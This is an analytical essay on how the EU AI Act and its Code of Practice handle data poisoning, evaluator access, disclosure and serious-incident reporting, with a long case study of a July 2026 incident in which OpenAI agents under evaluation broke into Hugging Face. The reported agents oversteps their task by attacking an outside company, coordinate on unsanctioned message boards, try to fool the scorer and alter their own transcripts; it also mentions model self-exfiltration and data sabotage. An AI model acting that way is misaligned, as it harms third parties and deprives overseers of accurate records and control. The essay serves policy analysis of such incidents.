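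Measure 3.1 of the Code lists reviewing training data for signs of "data poisoning or tampering" as an example of how a provider might gather information about a risk. Measure 5.1 lists cleaning the data as an example of a safety mitigation. Only Appendix 4.4 requires a check for tampering, and it exempts a provider that reduces the risk of sabotage in another way that it can justify.

Appendix 4.4 concerns insiders, not outsiders who plant misleading pages on the public internet in the hope that a provider will collect them for training. A check for tampering may still find these pages, because it does not depend on who altered the data. But a provider that checked only for changes made inside the company might claim to have satisfied Appendix 4.4. The duty to look for outside tampering follows more clearly from the general requirement to analyse and reduce systemic risks.

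Models weaker than a freely downloadable one are exempt from Commitment 6. This leaves another gap, because the exemption also removes the compulsory check for tampering. The provider must still assess and mitigate any systemic risk from the model, but reviewing and cleaning data are then only optional ways to do so.

A model could also tamper with training data. If a provider uses one model to write or select the training data for another, a fault or unwanted goal in the first could pass to the second. Appendix 4.4 refers to sabotage "carried out by models". The Model Report must describe how the provider has used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which lets the AI Office notice this dependence.

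A provider that finds suspicious data may only need to remove the bad examples and retrain if they got there by mistake. If someone planted them, the provider also has to look for other planted examples and find out who could change the data. It should treat the case as a possible attack until it has evidence otherwise, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than leaving a saboteur in place.

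### Access for evaluators and protection from theft

Testing a model thoroughly can make it less secure. Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity, the raw scores it uses to choose words, and its chain of thought. They also get the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Each additional person or connection is another possible route to the model for a thief. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could use a version that refuses almost nothing, without having to copy any weights.

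The Code resolves this conflict by attaching security conditions to access. Under Appendix 3.4, providers must consider the risks that deeper access creates and protect the evaluations accordingly. Outside evaluators qualify only if they have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The right to access also does not override the rule on background checks in Appendix 4.4, so a provider can vet outsiders who might reach unreleased weights.

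After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. A provider need not do this for a risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The provider may offer access over the internet, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It can also apply stricter security to the version with the fewest mitigations and give fewer people access to it. For example, 20 research groups might test the public version from their own offices while three test the less mitigated version in a guarded room.

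These rules leave providers considerable discretion, because "adequate" access has no fixed meaning. A company that feared an embarrassing result could cite security as a reason to restrict access. The Code limits this by requiring providers to publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators who test a model after release, and to describe in the Model Report what access outside evaluators had before release. The AI Office can then ask why a provider withheld something that its own staff used.

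Appendix 3.5 also limits how security staff can monitor outside evaluators for theft. A provider may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions and train the model to pass. The provider can still monitor who logs in and how much data leaves the system, or agree with the evaluators in advance on what it may inspect.

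### Publication and secrecy

Transparency involves a similar conflict. Lin and colleagues note that it helps people find faults and builds trust, but may also expose weaknesses to attackers. If a company publishes the exact wording that its filter fails to catch, researchers can check whether the company has fixed the problem, but criminals can try it on other models.

The Code gives the AI Office more information than the public. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can judge some of the evidence for themselves. The public summary required by Measure 10.2 contains only high-level descriptions of the results and mitigations, and providers remove details that would help an attacker.

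Providers also remove sensitive commercial information, which is a weaker reason for secrecy from the public's point of view. Measure 10.2 does not require them to give the reason for each omission, so a reader can't tell whether a missing test result would have helped an attacker or a competitor. A short note explaining each removal would reveal little to attackers or competitors.

Outside evaluators are a partial check because they can publish findings that the provider might prefer to leave out. Under Measure 3.5, a provider may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing as long as they follow certain rules, such as not intentionally endangering public safety. Evaluators must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, but the provider can't use it to delay publication by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, from the day it learns of the findings. The delay gives the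 provider time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, for instance if disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Some flaws justify this, since a provider might need months to retrain a model. But the Code sets no maximum for such a delay and names no one to review it. The evaluators could tell the AI Office about the flaw during the delay, so that officials could check whether the provider is using the time to fix it.

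## Serious incidents and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

If a flaw in a model has caused grave harm, the provider must tell the AI Office within days, whereas evaluators who find a flaw may have to wait six weeks before they publish it. The first major test of this reporting duty came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

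### What a provider must report, and when

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code sets the deadlines. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Harm | First report due within | Example of an accident | Example of an attack |
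|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A model that controls a power grid misreads its sensors and destroys equipment | Saboteurs use a model to destroy the same equipment |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | An agent breaks into another company to finish a harmless task | Criminals use a model to break into a hospital |
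| Death of a person | 10 days | A model recommends a fatal dose | A poisoner follows a model's instructions |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | An agent deletes a company's only copy of its records | A blackmailer has an agent delete them |

The accident and the attack in each row have the same deadline, which is practical because a provider may need weeks to find out whether anyone intended the harm. The Code doesn't explain why a breach has a shorter deadline than a death, but a likely reason is that an intruder may still be inside the system and officials may be able to warn other targets.

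The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the provider's response, but need not explain the cause. While the incident is unresolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The provider must therefore record whether a filter crashed (a failure) or somebody tricked it (a circumvention), since the two need different repairs.

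A provider can't reconstruct all this afterwards unless it has kept records. Samwald and colleagues explain in the Code's recitals that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices an incident. Signatories must therefore keep track of this information in advance. They must also look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and social media, and tell users and other companies how to report them.

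Providers have an incentive to keep quiet about doubtful cases. To reduce this incentive, the Code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes the same point in connection with its reporting template.

### What happened in July 2026

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. It describes an evaluation, started on 8 July, in which OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete.

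The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. Of the 533 agents active on the board during that phase, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

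Accounts of the motive differ. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank CEP, summarises a conference talk by OpenAI staff and writes that the model was trying to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution. The second explanation has more evidence because the investigators read the agents' reasoning. Locking away the answers would not have removed the motive to fool the scorer, but checking beforehand that every task could be solved might have removed much of it.

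The three researchers who investigated the incident spent only six days in total at OpenAI and relied on data that the company gave them, including more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, and they report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood Research notes that, according to OpenAI, this compromise continued after 13 July and agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

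The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, on the false assumption that the scorer would read them. They succeeded on a small scale, in parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. A root cause analysis depends on such records, so a provider has to store them where its agents can't change them.

### A safety incident and a security incident

By intent, the break-in was a safety failure, however well the agents coordinated it, because no person wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

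If the terms are defined by what needs protection, the break-in was a matter of both safety, because Hugging Face needed protection from OpenAI's models, and security, because OpenAI's own infrastructure did too. Under the umbrella usage, the whole event was a safety incident caused by a malfunction. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, likewise attributes the cyberattack to a malfunction during testing.

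The distinction made little practical difference to Hugging Face, because its staff had to find and remove intruders just as they would have if criminals had sent them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not stealing OpenAI's weights, so preventing such an attack falls mainly under the Code's Commitment 5, on safety. Once the attack has happened, however, it counts as a cybersecurity breach under Commitment 9. A company whose safety team handles Commitment 5 and whose security team handles breaches needs to decide in advance which team will write the incident report.

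### Which deadline applied

If the Code's reporting rules covered the break-in, the five-day deadline would fit best, because it applies to serious cybersecurity breaches and the Code includes "cyberattacks" among them. The two-day deadline would apply only if Hugging Face were critical infrastructure and the disruption were irreversible, which seems unlikely for a platform that hosts AI models.

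OpenAI must have known by 21 July that its models were involved, because the OECD's entry on the public disclosure has that date. Its first report was therefore due by 26 July, or earlier if it knew before going public.

However, the Act has its own definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) (reproduced by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). It covers the harms in the other three rows of the table but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. OpenAI could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms in the Act, such as serious harm to property. According to the OECD's entry, nobody stole customer data, which would support this argument.

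But on that reading, the Code's separate category for breaches would do little except shorten the deadline for harms that are already reportable. If a model copied its weights out of secure storage, the company would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. Under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in a way that serves the control of systemic risk, so a signatory such as OpenAI should treat a serious breach as reportable in itself. It is less certain that the Commission could enforce this against a company that had not signed.

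Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Two other OpenAI incidents show how unclear the reporting threshold is. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a dormant German wiki, writing roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was not clearly a security breach or serious harm. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had nevertheless filed an incident report. That same month, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

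The wiki might be better described as a "near miss", the Code's term for a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Act doesn't use this category. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) explains that, under the Code, near misses can oblige a provider to reassess its risk framework or update its Model Report. The provider does not have to report each one separately. This division is sensible as long as providers classify their incidents honestly, since people outside the company may not know about the ones it classifies as near misses.

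### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The deadline is irrelevant if the Act didn't apply to the test. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about an exemption for "research, testing and development" of models before they go on the market. The exemption, in Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether it still applies when a company plans a contained test but the model reaches the real world.

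Küsters argues for the narrow view that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and that the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) depends on access to the market. The facts partly support this view. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", so OpenAI may not count as its provider.

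There are three arguments for the opposite conclusion:

- **Purpose of the exemption.** It leaves researchers free to experiment while a model can't affect anyone outside. Once the agents were inside another company's systems, that reason no longer held.
- **Risks from development.** Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks that arise while a provider develops a model. The Code likewise applies Commitment 9 to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release.
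- **The second model.** GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, also took part, and Redwood Research attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it.

The last argument may be the strongest, but it depends on whether Sol was already on the EU market. MLex refers to "unreleased models" in the plural, while *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* describes only the other model as unreleased. If OpenAI had released Sol, the company was its provider, and the duty to report applies even if a model's involvement was indirect. If it had not, the Commission would have to rely on the first two arguments, which the wording of Article 2(8) makes hard to win.

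It would be strange if the legal outcome depended on a model that contributed 5% of the activity. A company could then avoid the duty by running its riskiest tests only on prototypes, which are often its most capable and least understood models. If the courts adopt the narrow view, lawmakers will have good reason to amend the exemption so that it ends when a test harms someone outside the company.

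The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in the tests described earlier. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope.

### What the AI Office knew, and what it could do

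OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office as well as to the public, according to Bastians and Herbosch. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). Informing officials may not amount to filing a report under Article 55(1)(c) with the contents that Commitment 9 requires. In the case of the German wiki, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report.

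The break-in happened three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, until then, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. OpenAI already had to report serious incidents, but officials could neither compel it to answer questions nor fine it for a poor answer. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the timing an "uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

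The delay probably hindered the Office less than this suggests. A company must provide an update on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks, so even if it had first reported on 26 July, it would have had to report again by 23 August, when the powers were in force. The Commission can also use its new powers to request documents about earlier events. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a company for something the company did, or failed to do, before 2 August. A case about safeguards that remained inadequate after that date would avoid the question.

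### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He doesn't name the recipients.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests at a summit in Dublin on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, quotes her as saying that they addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She added that AI must remain under human control. Euronews reported that the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents because it considered the documents they had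 volunteered insufficient.

The date of these more specific requests is uncertain, and Virkkunen's quoted remarks do not give one. Pixel Magazine's *UE prepara processos contra OpenAI e Anthropic por fugas de agentes* (2026), citing The Next Web, places them in October and reports that the Office asked how the agents had escaped and whether any target was in the EU. There were most likely two rounds of requests, a general one in August and, in October, one about the incidents. The date matters for judging OpenAI, which published its technical report on 26 August. If the Office sent the specific requests in October, it had already seen that report and still wanted more information.

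The question about EU targets matters because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. An attack that affected only American servers would be weaker evidence of such a risk, although the same model could just as easily have attacked European ones.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Office was preparing its first formal cases under the Act, against both companies. Faisal (2026) writes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the proceedings could open in December or slip into January, and that neither company had commented publicly on them. If the proceedings open, the Commission will have to take a position on the testing exemption, and the companies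 could challenge that position in court.

### Calls for liability rules

A fine would not compensate Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, has focused on compensation. In October, he spoke to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps the Commission left when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to claim damages. They also discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI product, and the case for a new European law.

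In the Hugging Face case, it is fairly clear who was responsible, since OpenAI developed the models and ran the test. A liability law would matter more if an outsider hijacked a customer's agent, because the model's provider, the agent's developer and the customer could each blame the others.

In September, Soares reported the Commission's general position that existing rules already give regulators the tools they need. This answers a complaint about regulators' powers better than one about compensation. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting unexpected behaviour and that it would publish a framework within weeks. That framework could lead to fuller disclosure, but it can't replace a legal threshold that applies equally to OpenAI's competitors.

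### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Office had 145 staff in late July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other figures are similar. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told Parliament the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

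The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts. Soares reports that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget, though Fortune (2026) described the expansion as already under way. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement and argued that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

In the Hugging Face case, someone reading one of the agents' 70,000 messages every minute would need about 29 40-hour weeks to finish, without looking at the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's response. Officials can use AI to search such material, as Wijk and colleagues did, and can require the provider to explain it. Three outside researchers established a great deal in six days at OpenAI, so a small team can be effective if it has good access. But OpenAI agreed to their visit and supplied the data. The AI Office needs enough experts to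 do similar work when companies are less cooperative, and to investigate several at once.

The Office also relies on outsiders to tell it what to investigate. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The whistleblower tool could be especially useful for incidents during internal tests, because employees may be the only people who know about them.
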